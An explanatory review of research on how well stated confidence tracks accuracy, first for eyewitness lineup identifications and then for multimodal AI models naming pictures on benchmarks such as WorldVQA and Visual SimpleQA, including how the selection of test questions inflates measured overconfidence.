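Researchers worked with the Robbery Division of the Houston Police Department on 348 lineups in 2013 to test whether confidence also indicates accuracy in police work. Each lineup had six photographs. None of the witnesses had known the suspect before the crime, and the investigators who ran the lineups did not know which photograph was the suspect's. Witnesses who picked someone rated their confidence at one of three levels.

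Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. There were five fillers for every suspect, so witnesses choosing at random would have picked fillers far more often. Wixted and Wells use the 17 filler picks, which are known errors, to estimate how many of the 72 suspect picks were also wrong. If the lineups were fair, witnesses should mistakenly pick an innocent suspect about as often as any one filler, or 17/5, which is about 3 times. That leaves 69 correct picks out of 72, or 96%. If the lineups were so unfair that witnesses picked innocent suspects as often as all five fillers together, 17 of the 72 picks would have been wrong and accuracy would have been 76%.

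A more formal analysis put the accuracy of suspect picks at about 97% for high confidence and close to 50% for low confidence. It also estimated that 65% of the lineups contained an innocent suspect. The researchers fitted a signal detection model to the witnesses' choices because they could not count the innocent suspects directly. In a real case, nobody knows for certain who is guilty (Wixted and Mickes, 2025, *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*).

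If every suspect were innocent and every lineup fair, suspects would receive about one-sixth of the picks at each level of confidence; if every suspect were guilty, they would receive a much larger share, especially at high confidence. The real counts fell in between. A modest surplus of suspect picks could mean that few suspects were guilty and witnesses remembered them well, or that many were guilty and witnesses remembered them poorly. How the surplus changes with confidence helps to separate these possibilities. The researchers adjusted the share of guilty suspects, the strength of memory and the criterion for each level of confidence until the model's predictions matched the real counts as closely as possible.

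Wixted and Mickes, who both worked on the original study, defend the 65%. They compared the Houston results with those of a laboratory experiment that copied the main features of the field study but had a known culprit, and reached similar conclusions. They also ran new analyses of the Houston data, which they say are evidence against the suspicion that unfair lineups distorted the estimates. The laboratory comparison is the stronger defence because it can be checked against known facts, but it cannot establish who was guilty in Houston.

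A smaller field study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, fits the same pattern. Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri (2006) recorded rapid identifications that witnesses made with complete certainty. When the suspect was a stranger to the witness, 25 of 26 such identifications were of the suspect, compared with about 60% of less confident ones. The researchers did not test whether these lineups were fair.

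How quickly a witness chooses also helps indicate whether the choice is right. In *Confidence and Response Time as Indicators of Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, Seale-Carlisle, Colloff and colleagues (2019) showed online participants a film of a man spraying graffiti, had them play Tetris for five minutes and then showed them a six-person lineup. They analysed the answers of 890 participants. Those who chose quickly were more often right, even when the comparison was limited to people with high confidence. The researchers report that response time was also informative for the real witnesses in Houston. A court that knows a witness was certain can therefore learn more from how long the witness took to choose.

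### How confidence grows afterwards

Jennifer Thompson looked at the photographs for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." She grew more certain after the police encouraged her, and she confidently identified Cotton at the 1985 trial. In 2000, after DNA had cleared him, she wrote that she had been "completely confident" in that first identification.

Thompson's memory of her own confidence had changed, and experiments can reproduce this. Wells and Bradfield published the best-known demonstration in 1998. In such experiments, witnesses make a mistaken identification, and the experimenter tells some of them something like "Good, you identified the suspect". The experimenter then asks all of them how confident they were at the time of the identification, before any praise. Witnesses who heard the praise remember being more confident than those who did not. They also remember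 having a better view of the culprit and paying more attention.

A meta-analysis by Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014) put the increase in confidence at about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a bell curve, this lifts an average witness above 84% of witnesses who heard nothing. Most witnesses deny that the remark affected them, but Wells and Bradfield found that those who denied it had changed just as much as those who admitted it. Asking witnesses to think back to the lineup therefore does not recover their original confidence.

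Feedback raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, so it harms discrimination as well as calibration. An equal increase for everyone would harm only calibration. Suppose accurate witnesses are at first one standard deviation more confident than mistaken ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76. If feedback raises confidence by a full standard deviation in the mistaken group and half of one in the accurate group, the AUROC falls to about 0.64.

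Police praise inflates a witness's confidence, and so does learning that another witness picked the same person, seeing the suspect again, or preparing for cross-examination. A witness who sees the defendant in a photograph, at a hearing and at trial will find the face more familiar each time, and can mistake this familiarity for a memory of the crime.

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), written for American judges, describes the case of Uriah Courtney, who received a life sentence for a sexual assault. When the victim first saw his photograph, she told police that it was the "most similar" but that she was "not sure", and put her confidence at 60%. At the trial she said she was sure and would never forget his face. A passer-by who had seen the attacker was equally certain. Courtney had served eight years when a DNA test excluded him and pointed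 to a man who lived near the scene. Two other pristine conditions were missing. Only two of the five fillers had facial hair, although the witnesses had described a man with a goatee, and the officer who ran the lineup knew which man was the suspect.

According to Wixted and Wells, in most cases where DNA cleared someone an eyewitness had misidentified, the witness had low confidence at first. On this reading, the courts' mistake was to rely on the witness's later confidence, when the initial statement would often have been a warning. But jurors may not heed such a warning. Jones, Williams and Brewer (2008) found that mock jurors gave less weight to a witness's early doubts if the witness explained them away, for example by saying that they had been nervous.

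### Witnesses who saw little

Police can control how they run a lineup, but not the lighting, the distance or how long the witness saw the culprit during the crime. Wixted and Wells suggest that these conditions may matter less than people think when a witness is highly confident. Witnesses who had a poor view should find no face that strongly matches their memory, so few of them should claim to be certain. Those few should be about as accurate as confident witnesses who had a good view.

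Palmer and colleagues (2013) showed some participants a person for either 5 or 90 seconds, and tested others either immediately or a week later. The short view and the delay both reduced overall accuracy, but highly confident identifications were equally accurate in each case. Other researchers found much the same when the culprit carried a weapon, and when the culprit and witness were of different races.

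Researchers have since found exceptions to this suggestion. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, list experiments in which highly confident adults were less accurate than the suggestion predicts. These adults included witnesses who viewed the culprit from various distances between 12.5 and 110 metres, faced several poor conditions at once, were bad at recognising faces in general, or took a long time to choose. In one experiment, accuracy was lower after a delay of only ten minutes. Moore and colleagues count anything below 95% as an exception, because Wixted and Wells called confident witnesses "remarkably accurate" and gave 95–100% as the typical range. By that standard, 90% accuracy refutes the hypothesis, even though it would still be useful to a detective.

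Wixted and Mickes reply that the laboratory and Houston data agree on the main point, which is that far fewer witnesses express high confidence when conditions are poor, but those who do remain highly accurate. They leave open whether this holds when conditions are extremely poor. Mickes and Wixted had accepted in 2021 that the relationship between confidence and accuracy must break down at some low level of memory strength.

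The disagreement is partly about how well people understand their own memories. To stay calibrated, a witness with a weak memory must demand a closer match before claiming to be certain. Adults seem to make most of this adjustment, but Moore and colleagues point out that the theory does not specify how weak a memory must be before they fail to make it, and that in a real case nobody knows how strong the witness's memory is. This is a serious practical objection, because a researcher who sees that only three people in a hundred were confident after a poor view can conclude that the group was appropriately cautious, but a juror who sees one confident witness cannot tell whether that person was one of the cautious ones.

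The share of lineups that contain the culprit causes a similar difficulty. The 97.1% from the pooled experiments applies when that share is 50%. The figure would fall to about 95% if the share were 35%, as estimated for Houston, and to about 79% if it were 10%. In a national US survey, more than a third of investigators said they needed no evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup.

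The proportion of innocent people can also change after the lineup. Wixted and Wells illustrate this with 10,000 highly confident identifications, of which 2% are wrong. Suppose all 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial, while 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty. Only 294 guilty defendants then go to trial:

share of defendants who are guilty = 294 / (294 + 200) = 60%

The witnesses are as accurate as before, but two in five of the confident identifications that juries hear about are now mistaken. The numbers are invented, and innocent people sometimes plead guilty too, but the example shows why a court cannot apply an accuracy figure from lineup experiments directly to a particular defendant.

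### Children who were very sure

Much of the research on confidence has used young adults, but Moore and colleagues tested 485 children aged 5 to 8, 357 aged 9 to 13, and 213 adults. They watched a virtual-reality film in which two men approached a woman on a park bench, grabbed a bag each and ran off. The men were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Participants then saw two lineups, one for each thief, but only one lineup contained the thief. They rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "very unsure" to "very sure", illustrated with emojis, after practising with easy and impossible questions. The staff had never seen the film, so they could not hint at the answer.

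Children who were "very sure" picked the thief 22 times. In the lineups without him, "very sure" children picked somebody 102 times. Dividing those mistakes among six people gives an estimate of 17 picks of an innocent suspect:

suspect accuracy = 22 / (22 + 102/6) = 56%

Random picks would be right 50% of the time. The older children were right about 70% of the time, but this figure rests on only six correct picks. The younger children were barely above chance. Seeing the thieves for longer made little difference. Highly confident picks were right 52% of the time after the short film and 58% after the long one. The researchers followed the pristine procedures and concluded that the pristine-conditions hypothesis did not hold.

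Almost none of the adults, by contrast, claimed to be very sure. In the lineups that contained the thief, adults gave the highest confidence rating in 6 of 213 decisions, and never for a correct pick. Children aged 5 to 8 gave it in 147 of 484. Memory was poor in every group, with a d′ between 0.14 and 0.66. The adults apparently noticed this and lowered their confidence, as the theory predicts, while many of the young children did not. The study is therefore a clear warning about young children with weak memories, but it cannot show how accurate highly confident adults would have been.

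Moore and colleagues did not expect memory to be so poor and cannot explain why it was. The participants had two thieves to watch and a whole park to look at, and the picture in the headset may have been less sharp than normal sight. The researchers had also planned to collect 30 to 40 highly confident identifications in each group, but stopped early when they realised this would take years. An earlier study with good viewing conditions, by Winsor and colleagues (2021), found much higher accuracy among highly confident children: 87% at ages 4 to 6, 91% at ages 7 to 9 and 97% at ages 10 to 17. The two studies suggest that young children can use confidence sensibly when they remember a face well, but have trouble telling when their memory of it is poor.

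### Lookalikes from a face search

Police now use face-recognition software to find suspects, which can make a lineup unfair. An officer takes a picture of the culprit from a security camera and searches a gallery of driving-licence or booking photographs for the most similar face. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the software can still return the closest match, who is innocent. The larger the gallery, the more closely that person is likely to resemble the culprit. Police may then put the person in a lineup and show it to a witness who remembers the culprit's face.

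Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested how much gallery size matters. They used police booking photographs of adult African-American men and chose eight of the men as culprits. For each culprit, a face-recognition program found the most similar other man in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs. All of a culprit's lineups used the same five fillers, who were the 21st to 25th most similar faces available in the 5,000-photograph gallery.

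The 104 participants, recruited at the University of Notre Dame, each took part in six lineups. To learn a culprit's face, they studied one photograph of him and then sorted eight others by whether they showed him, repeating this until they got it right. After a one-minute break, they saw six photographs one at a time, said whether each showed the man they had learned, and rated their confidence in any pick from 1 to 10.

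| Lineup | Picked the culprit or lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked no one | Mean confidence in a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.46 |
| Lookalike from 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.80 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.44 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.18 |

Participants picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the lookalike from either of the other two, and both differences were statistically significant. The table also shows how unfair the lineup had become. With the 500-photograph gallery, participants picked somebody in about 40% of the lineups, so each of the six faces would have been picked in 6.7% if nobody stood out. They picked the lookalike in 8.2%, which is close to that equal share. With the largest gallery, an equal share would have been 10.4%, but they picked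 the lookalike in 20.2%. A researcher who estimated false identifications by dividing mistaken picks by six, as researchers had to in most of the studies in the 2017 analysis, would have missed about half of those made with the largest gallery.

Argueta and colleagues' results only partly support the claim in their abstract that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Mean confidence in a wrong pick was significantly higher with the 24,000-photograph gallery than with the 5,000-photograph one (p = .012), but not significantly higher than with the 500-photograph one (p = .205). It also fell slightly between the smallest gallery and the middle one. The averages include picks of fillers, so they do not show how confident participants were when they picked the lookalike.

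Confidence was still informative when participants picked someone. Those who did so when the culprit was present were clearly more confident than those who did so when he was absent, even with the largest gallery. Participants who picked nobody showed no such difference, which agrees with the older finding about non-choosers. Their confidence averaged 6.81 when they had missed the culprit and between 6.77 and 7.00 when they were right that he was absent.

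The experiment has limits. Only 104 of the lineups contained a lookalike from the largest gallery, and these came in a second phase with two different culprits, so part of the increase may reflect the particular faces. The participants had studied photographs at leisure, unlike most witnesses to a crime. But police search much larger galleries. The gallery held about 49 million photographs in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the ninth.

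Face-search software and eyewitnesses both rely on appearance. When a witness picks a suspect whom detectives found through fingerprints or a tip, the resemblance is new evidence. But if a search selected the suspect for looking like the culprit, the witness's pick partly repeats what the search already established. Someone who asks a chatbot to name a mushroom and then checks the answer against pictures of that species has a similar problem, because a harmful lookalike can pass both tests.

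Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom American police wrongly arrested after a face search and a witness's mistaken pick from a lineup. In 2023, Detroit police arrested one of them, Porcha Woodruff, over a carjacking. A face search using a security camera image had returned an old booking photograph of her. Police then put an old driving-licence photograph of her in the lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

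As one remedy, Wixted and Wells recommend that whenever police find a suspect through a security-camera picture or a sketch, they choose fillers who resemble that image as closely as the suspect does. Witnesses may then pick fillers more often, but police can recognise those mistakes. A stricter Indiana law, which took effect in 2026, bars police from holding a lineup with a suspect they identified by face recognition unless they have other evidence that the person committed the crime.

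## How well stated confidence works when models name what they see

Highly confident adults viewing fair lineups were right about 85% of the time when every mistaken pick is counted. This is the closest human benchmark for a multimodal model that names what it sees. Test results vary widely on how far a model's stated confidence can be trusted. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) among the models tested was 38 percentage points in one test from January 2026 and 7 points in another from 2025.

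### Naming 3,500 pictures

Moonshot AI, the company that makes the Kimi models, built the January test, *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026). Its 3,500 questions about pictures are meant to measure only whether a model can correctly name what it sees. One question shows a small bird and asks what it is (a chestnut shortwing). Others ask for a landmark, a logo, a film or the exact model of a phone. About a third of the questions are in Chinese.

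The annotators left out pictures with labels or watermarks that revealed the answer, and questions that required a calculation or a second fact. They also discarded pictures that nearly matched ones in two large public collections, because models may have seen those in training. Google's Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each picture was enough to determine the answer, and a person who did not know the answer tried to give it. A language model graded the replies, and human checkers disagreed with 3 of the 160 grades they reviewed. A true but vague reply, such as "dog" for a Bichon Frise, counted as wrong.

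The calibration test prompted models to "give your best guess" and add a confidence score from 0 to 100%. A model that followed this instruction could not decline to answer, so it had to express any doubt through the score. The prompt did not specify what the score referred to, so a model that replied "a white wading bird, probably a little egret" might have given its confidence in the species or in the whole description.

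All five models in the calibration test were overconfident. Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 had the lowest expected calibration error, at 37.9 points, followed by GPT-5.1 at 42.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 44.0. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B did worst, with 64.8 points for the version that reasons at length before answering and 69.0 for the standard "Instruct" version.

Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of at least 95% in over 85% of cases. This puts a ceiling on how accurate its most confident answers can have been. In the main test, which did not ask for confidence, it named 47.4% of the pictures correctly. Suppose its accuracy was the same in the calibration test, and that every right answer was among those it gave with at least 95% confidence:

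accuracy at 95–100% confidence ≤ 47.4 / 85 = 56%

Even on this generous assumption, more than four in ten of its nearly certain names were wrong.

### Working back to the average confidence

Zhou and colleagues do not give each model's average confidence, but their other figures make it possible to estimate it. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, all the gaps that ECE averages point the same way, and taking their absolute values makes no difference:

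ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × (average confidence_b − accuracy_b) = mean confidence − accuracy

When a model's mean confidence is at least as high as its accuracy in every bin, its ECE equals its overall mean confidence minus its overall accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference, borrowed from psychology, as its measure of overconfidence. In such cases, adding ECE to accuracy gives mean confidence, which for Kimi K2.5 is 46.3 + 37.9 = 84.2%.

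| Model (January 2026) | Accuracy | ECE, in points | Estimated mean confidence | Accuracy / mean confidence | Published "slope" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 37.9 | 84.2% | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 44.0 | 91.4% | 0.519 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 42.3 | 66.8% | 0.367 | 0.396 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 23.5% | 69.0 | 92.5% | 0.254 | 0.252 |

These estimates are rough. The accuracies come from the main test, which used a slightly different prompt, and exclude pictures of famous people, whom several companies' models often refuse to name. GPT-5.1 also declined 16.3% of the questions in the main test, and it might have answered some of those correctly when the prompt asked for a best guess. If a model was underconfident in some bins, its true mean confidence was lower than the estimate.

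In the table, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same ECE, even though GPT-5.1 was about 25 points less confident and 23 points less accurate. Zhou and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 was the only one of the five models to make substantial use of low confidence levels, and they consider its estimates more honest than Kimi K2.5's despite its higher ECE. Kimi and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally accurate, so Kimi's lower ECE comes almost entirely from stating lower confidence.

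When a model's confidence hardly varies, its ECE mostly reflects how hard the questions are. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, using token probability instead of stated confidence. A small Qwen model answered 2,000 picture questions with a mean confidence of 99.9%, and every answer fell in the top bin. Only 55.6% of the answers were right, so its ECE must be about 44 points. On easier questions, the same confidence would have produced a low ECE. Ferdous found much the same with stated confidence. A small model's ECE was between about 2 and 12 points in most conditions but rose to 65 when the pictures were very dark. Its stated confidence stayed nearly constant, so the ECE changed mostly because its accuracy did.

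### A slope that is close to a ratio

WorldVQA's second measure is a "weighted average slope", which is ideally 1. Kimi's own summary, *Introducing WorldVQA*, describes it as measuring the correlation between accuracy and confidence, and how sensitive one is to the other. A reader could take this to mean that a high slope shows good discrimination.

Neither the paper nor the summary gives a formula for the slope, but the last two columns of the table suggest that it is close to accuracy divided by mean confidence. The two values are identical for Kimi K2.5 and differ by 0.002 for Qwen, 0.022 for Gemini and 0.029 for GPT-5.1. The two larger gaps might arise because the researchers averaged the ratio bin by bin, or because accuracy changed with the prompt.

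Such a ratio is a poor measure of discrimination. The invented Model A, which is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, has a perfect ratio of 1 even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model B's confidence separates them perfectly, but its ratio is only 0.60/0.954, or 0.63.

WorldVQA provides good evidence that the five models were overconfident on its questions, but much weaker evidence about whether a name given at 95% confidence is more reliable than one given at 70%. An AUROC would measure this, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one. For Gemini 3 Pro, knowing this would help only with the minority of names it gave at lower confidence, unless the small differences between 95% and 100% also track accuracy.

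### Much smaller errors on Visual SimpleQA

Xuan and colleagues had reported far better results in 2025. They gave ten models Visual SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions about images, and several other tests. The table compares seven of the models' results on Visual SimpleQA with their results on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures.

| Model (2025) | Visual SimpleQA accuracy | Visual SimpleQA ECE, in points | MathVista accuracy | MathVista ECE, in points |
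|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 66.5% | 6.9 | 48.5% | 38.8 |
| o3 | 73.6% | 8.5 | 50.0% | 24.2 |
| o1 | 70.6% | 14.5 | 46.7% | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.2% | 25.2 | 45.5% | 41.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.1% | 27.5 | 47.9% | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49.6% | 37.1 | 49.9% | 46.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Thinking | 39.3% | 47.6 | 46.7% | 47.5 |

No model was evaluated on both this test and WorldVQA's calibration test, so the results cannot be compared directly. The figures still help to separate two reasons for the disagreement.

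One reason GPT-4.1 had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on Visual SimpleQA than Gemini 3 Pro had on WorldVQA is that the questions in Visual SimpleQA were easier for the leading models. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 67.1% and its ECE was 27.5 points. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was the sum of these, about 94.6%, slightly higher than the estimate for Gemini. Its ECE was still 16 points lower than Gemini's because it was right more often. With the same confidence but Gemini's accuracy of 47.4%, its ECE would have been about 47 points.

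o4-mini answered the same questions as GPT-4.1 with almost the same accuracy but had a quarter of its ECE, so the difference must come from the confidence it stated, not from the difficulty of the questions. OpenAI trained both o3 and o4-mini to work with the image itself while reasoning, and Xuan and colleagues suspect that this helps. In *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) found a related difference on illustrated Vietnamese exam questions, where models that reason at length before answering were much less overconfident than models that do not.

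The method also favoured low calibration errors. Xuan and colleagues calculated the ECE on Visual SimpleQA only from questions a model attempted, so a model could lower its ECE by declining the ones it was least sure of. They also told models to reason step by step before stating their confidence, an instruction that WorldVQA's prompt did not include.

This good calibration may carry over poorly to other sets of questions. On MathVista, o4-mini had an ECE of 38.8 points at an accuracy of 48.5%, almost the same combination as Kimi K2.5 on WorldVQA. If o4-mini was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence must have been about 87%, which is apparently higher than on Visual SimpleQA, where it got more answers right. All the models in the table got between 45% and 50% right on MathVista, so the differences in ECE there come mostly from confidence. Of these models, o3 was clearly the best calibrated,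 though its ECE was still 24 points. MathVista consists of mathematical problems rather than identification, so o3 might be better or worse calibrated on hard pictures of birds.

### Naming things in video

*Video SimpleQA* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 1,504 questions about videos. Each question requires the model to recognise something and then recall one or more facts about it. For instance, one video shows a dance, and the model must name the national rugby team famous for performing it before matches. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with accuracy in bands of ten points.

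Accuracy was mostly below stated confidence for every model in the comparison except o3, which was well calibrated. This is the second test in which o3 stood out, but the evidence is weaker because o3 also graded the answers, including its own.

Recognising what the video showed was usually the hardest step. For questions with four steps, Cao and colleagues also asked about each step separately. They used an F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share of attempted questions it answers correctly. o3 scored 74.9 for recognition and between 88.8 and 95.3 for the later facts. GPT-4o scored 59.1 for recognition and at least 80.9 for each later step. A model can therefore answer wrongly because of a mistaken identification at the start, even when it knows all the later facts.

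Five people also answered 200 of the questions without looking anything up. They got 59.0% right and 18.5% wrong, and left 22.5% unanswered. On the full set, o3 got 66.3% right and 33.6% wrong, and left only 0.1% unanswered. It was right more often than the people, but also wrong nearly twice as often. The people showed they were unsure by not answering, while a user of o3 would have had to notice its low confidence figures.

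### Tests that leave out what models get right

WorldVQA's accuracies are low partly because of how Moonshot built it. The researchers gave the candidate questions to five leading models, which they do not name, and discarded every question that all five got right. They sorted the rest by how many models had succeeded and randomly removed some of the easy ones. In the finished set, 31% of the questions are easy, 41% are medium (one or two of the five models got them right), and 28% are hard (none did).

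These shares put a limit on how well the five screening models can have done on the finished set. At most four of them got any easy question right, and at most two got any medium one right:

average accuracy ≤ 0.31 × 4/5 + 0.41 × 2/5 + 0.28 × 0 = 41%

This limit would hold no matter how good the five models were. If their stated confidence averaged 90%, their average overconfidence on these questions had to be at least 49 percentage points.

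Screening of this kind can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose one of the five screening models is 80% sure of its answers to 100 questions and gets 80 right. The other four models all answer 50 of those 80 correctly, so the researchers discard those 50 questions. The model got 30 of the remaining 50 right, or 60%. It now appears 20 points too confident, although its answers and confidence have not changed. Because models tend to succeed on the same questions, screening also makes models outside the panel look more overconfident, but usually by less.

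Zhou and colleagues defend the screening as a way to keep the test useful for future models. They rechecked the hard questions for unclear pictures and wrong answers, and they show that harder questions tend to concern things people write about less often. The screening is reasonable for ranking models by knowledge, but it makes the results a poor guide to how much a user should trust a model that is 95% sure of an ordinary photograph. Someone who learned from WorldVQA to treat Gemini's 95% as about 50% might distrust it far too much on pictures of common dogs and famous buildings.

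But screening probably doesn't account for all of the overconfidence. Of every 100 WorldVQA questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 85 with at least 95% confidence, and at least 38 of those answers were wrong. If that confidence were justified, no more than about 5% would be wrong, so 38 mistakes would require at least 760 such answers. Moonshot would therefore have had to remove about 675 questions that Gemini answered correctly and confidently for every 100 it kept, which implies an original pool of some 27,000 questions. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many they removed, but 27,000 seems a very large number for ten annotators to have collected.

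Video SimpleQA used a similar filter, discarding the questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max all got right. Because o3 was not one of those four models, the filter may have lowered its accuracy less than theirs, which could account for a little of its better calibration.

A grammar test shows how much the selection of test items can affect scores. *M-GATE* (2026) tested whether language models could detect grammatical errors, and favoured items that had fooled at least two of five models. The leading models scored near chance on these items. On 541 ordinary errors not selected for difficulty, they scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 higher on the ordinary errors than on the selected ones. The test used text and did not measure confidence, but a model that was equally confident on both sets would have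 looked badly overconfident only on the selected errors.

### The same argument about people

Psychologists had a similar dispute about human overconfidence. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suggested that much overconfidence came from the way researchers chose their questions. People rely on clues that usually work. For example, the warmer of two European or American cities usually lies further south. But a quiz writer may prefer to ask about exceptions such as Rome and New York, since Rome is warmer in winter but further north. A person whose confidence matches how well the clue works in general will then be overconfident on the quiz.

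Several studies found that overconfidence shrank or disappeared when researchers used representative questions instead of tricky ones. Critics replied that the representative questions were also easier, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the improvement. The same objection applies to a comparison between WorldVQA and Visual SimpleQA, which differ both in difficulty and in how their makers chose the questions.

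Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without selecting questions that models get wrong. In their LifeEval test, they gave language models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models then stated how likely their guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers took the real probability from American life tables. With the hardest margin, one year, the 11 models stated an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%, so difficulty alone was enough to produce overconfidence.

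Michael and colleagues measured how much models' overconfidence rose as questions got harder, and found that it varied greatly between models. A value of 0 means confidence fell as much as the chance of success, and a value near 1 means it hardly changed. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six ordinary chat models, and Claude Haiku 3 reached 0.996. These were text-only tests of models from 2024 and 2025. In the researchers' other tests, models were underconfident on questions about science trivia and reading passages, which they usually answered correctly.

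A hard test can therefore expose a model's real failure to lower its confidence when it has less evidence. Selecting questions based on the models' own mistakes raises the measured calibration error further, and no model could avoid this increase by judging difficulty better. WorldVQA's ECE includes both effects, and only results on the discarded questions could show how much each contributes.

### Results from later in 2026

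Models can be as overconfident on text questions as they are on WorldVQA, so calibration errors this large don't require difficulty with images. *MSQA* (July 2026) asked models short factual questions in text about many cultures. ECE ranged from 34.1 points for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting to 68.2 for Qwen3-Next, almost the same range as on WorldVQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, had an ECE of 39.1. Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence.

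*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, August 2026) reports calibration results for newer multimodal models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The task was closer to choosing than to free naming. A model saw a numbered grid of 12 to 18 dogs, baskets or abstract shapes and had to find the one a person had described. It then stated its confidence from 0 to 100. With a full description and no chance to ask questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 87.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 65.8%.

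In another version, the models got no description and had to find the item by asking yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell to 56.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59.7% for GPT-5.5. Across the eight models, stated confidence also tended to fall, but by less than accuracy, so overconfidence was greater than with a full description. This is the hard-easy effect again, but here the researchers made the same pictures harder to identify by withholding information.

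Wang and Rambow also calculated ECE but left it out of their main results because its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.96. Ranking the results by ECE would have nearly reversed the ranking by accuracy and added little information. In their study, models could sometimes revise an earlier choice after learning more. GPT-5.4 did so six times, and its confidence rose by an average of 11.2 points even though none of the revisions corrected a mistake.

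There seem to be no comparable calibration results on naming pictures for models released in the second half of 2026. The latest WorldVQA scores cover only accuracy. In November, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* that two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, got 17.5% and 20.5% right. Models that reason at length also had trouble recognising what a picture showed. On another set of picture questions, the researchers found that four such models misidentified the subject in 76.3% of their wrong answers. When given the subject's name instead of the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

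The most recent evidence on confidence comes from Wang and Rambow, who used a task in which the described item was always somewhere in the grid. A model that chose the nearest match could pick the wrong dog, for example, but the task did not test whether it would recognize that the described dog was missing.

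## Deciding whether two images show the same individual

A model that answers "same" to every pair of photographs is right half the time if half the pairs show the same individual. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, where LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna answered "same" for every pair of animal photographs and scored 50%. Repeating one answer would score lower on a test of naming species, because no one species accounts for half of a varied set of pictures.

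A milder lean toward one answer also distorts accuracy. In the same test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B told animals apart better than the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (d′ of 0.66 against 0.52), but it got fewer pairs right (55.9% against 60.2%) because it answered "same" far too readily. The smaller model's criterion c was −1.32, where a negative value means a lean toward "same", and the larger model's was +0.15.

### Telling whale sharks and zebras apart

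These results come from Bio-VQA, a benchmark of biological images. Its matching questions use five catalogues of individual whale sharks, beluga whales, spotted hyenas, leopards and Grevy's zebras. For each question, the models were given two photographs side by side in one image and had to say whether the main subjects were the same animal. They had to answer only "Yes" or "No", without reasoning first. All 18 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had between 3.75 and 38.4 billion parameters. The leading closed models might do better.

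Rayeed and colleagues made three sets of 1,000 image pairs from each catalogue, and half the pairs in each set showed the same animal. They controlled the difficulty using DINOv2, a model that turns images into lists of numbers that can be compared to measure how alike two images are.

- Easy pairs showed either one animal in two very similar photographs, often taken seconds apart, or two animals that looked nothing alike.
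- Random pairs ignored appearance.
- Hard pairs showed either one animal in two photographs that looked very different, or two animals that looked very much alike.

The researchers compared only photographs taken from similar viewpoints, because otherwise most hard pairs of the same animal would have shown its left side in one photograph and its right side in the other. The table gives the average d′ of the 18 models.

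| Catalogue | Easy pairs | Random pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale shark | 2.81 | 0.28 | −0.91 |
| Spotted hyena | 1.74 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Grevy's zebra | 1.35 | 0.39 | −0.60 |
| Leopard | 1.28 | 0.52 | −0.19 |
| Beluga whale | 0.51 | 0.38 | −0.76 |

Belugas were difficult even in the easy set. They have no unique pattern, so an observer has to identify them by their scars, which change between sightings.

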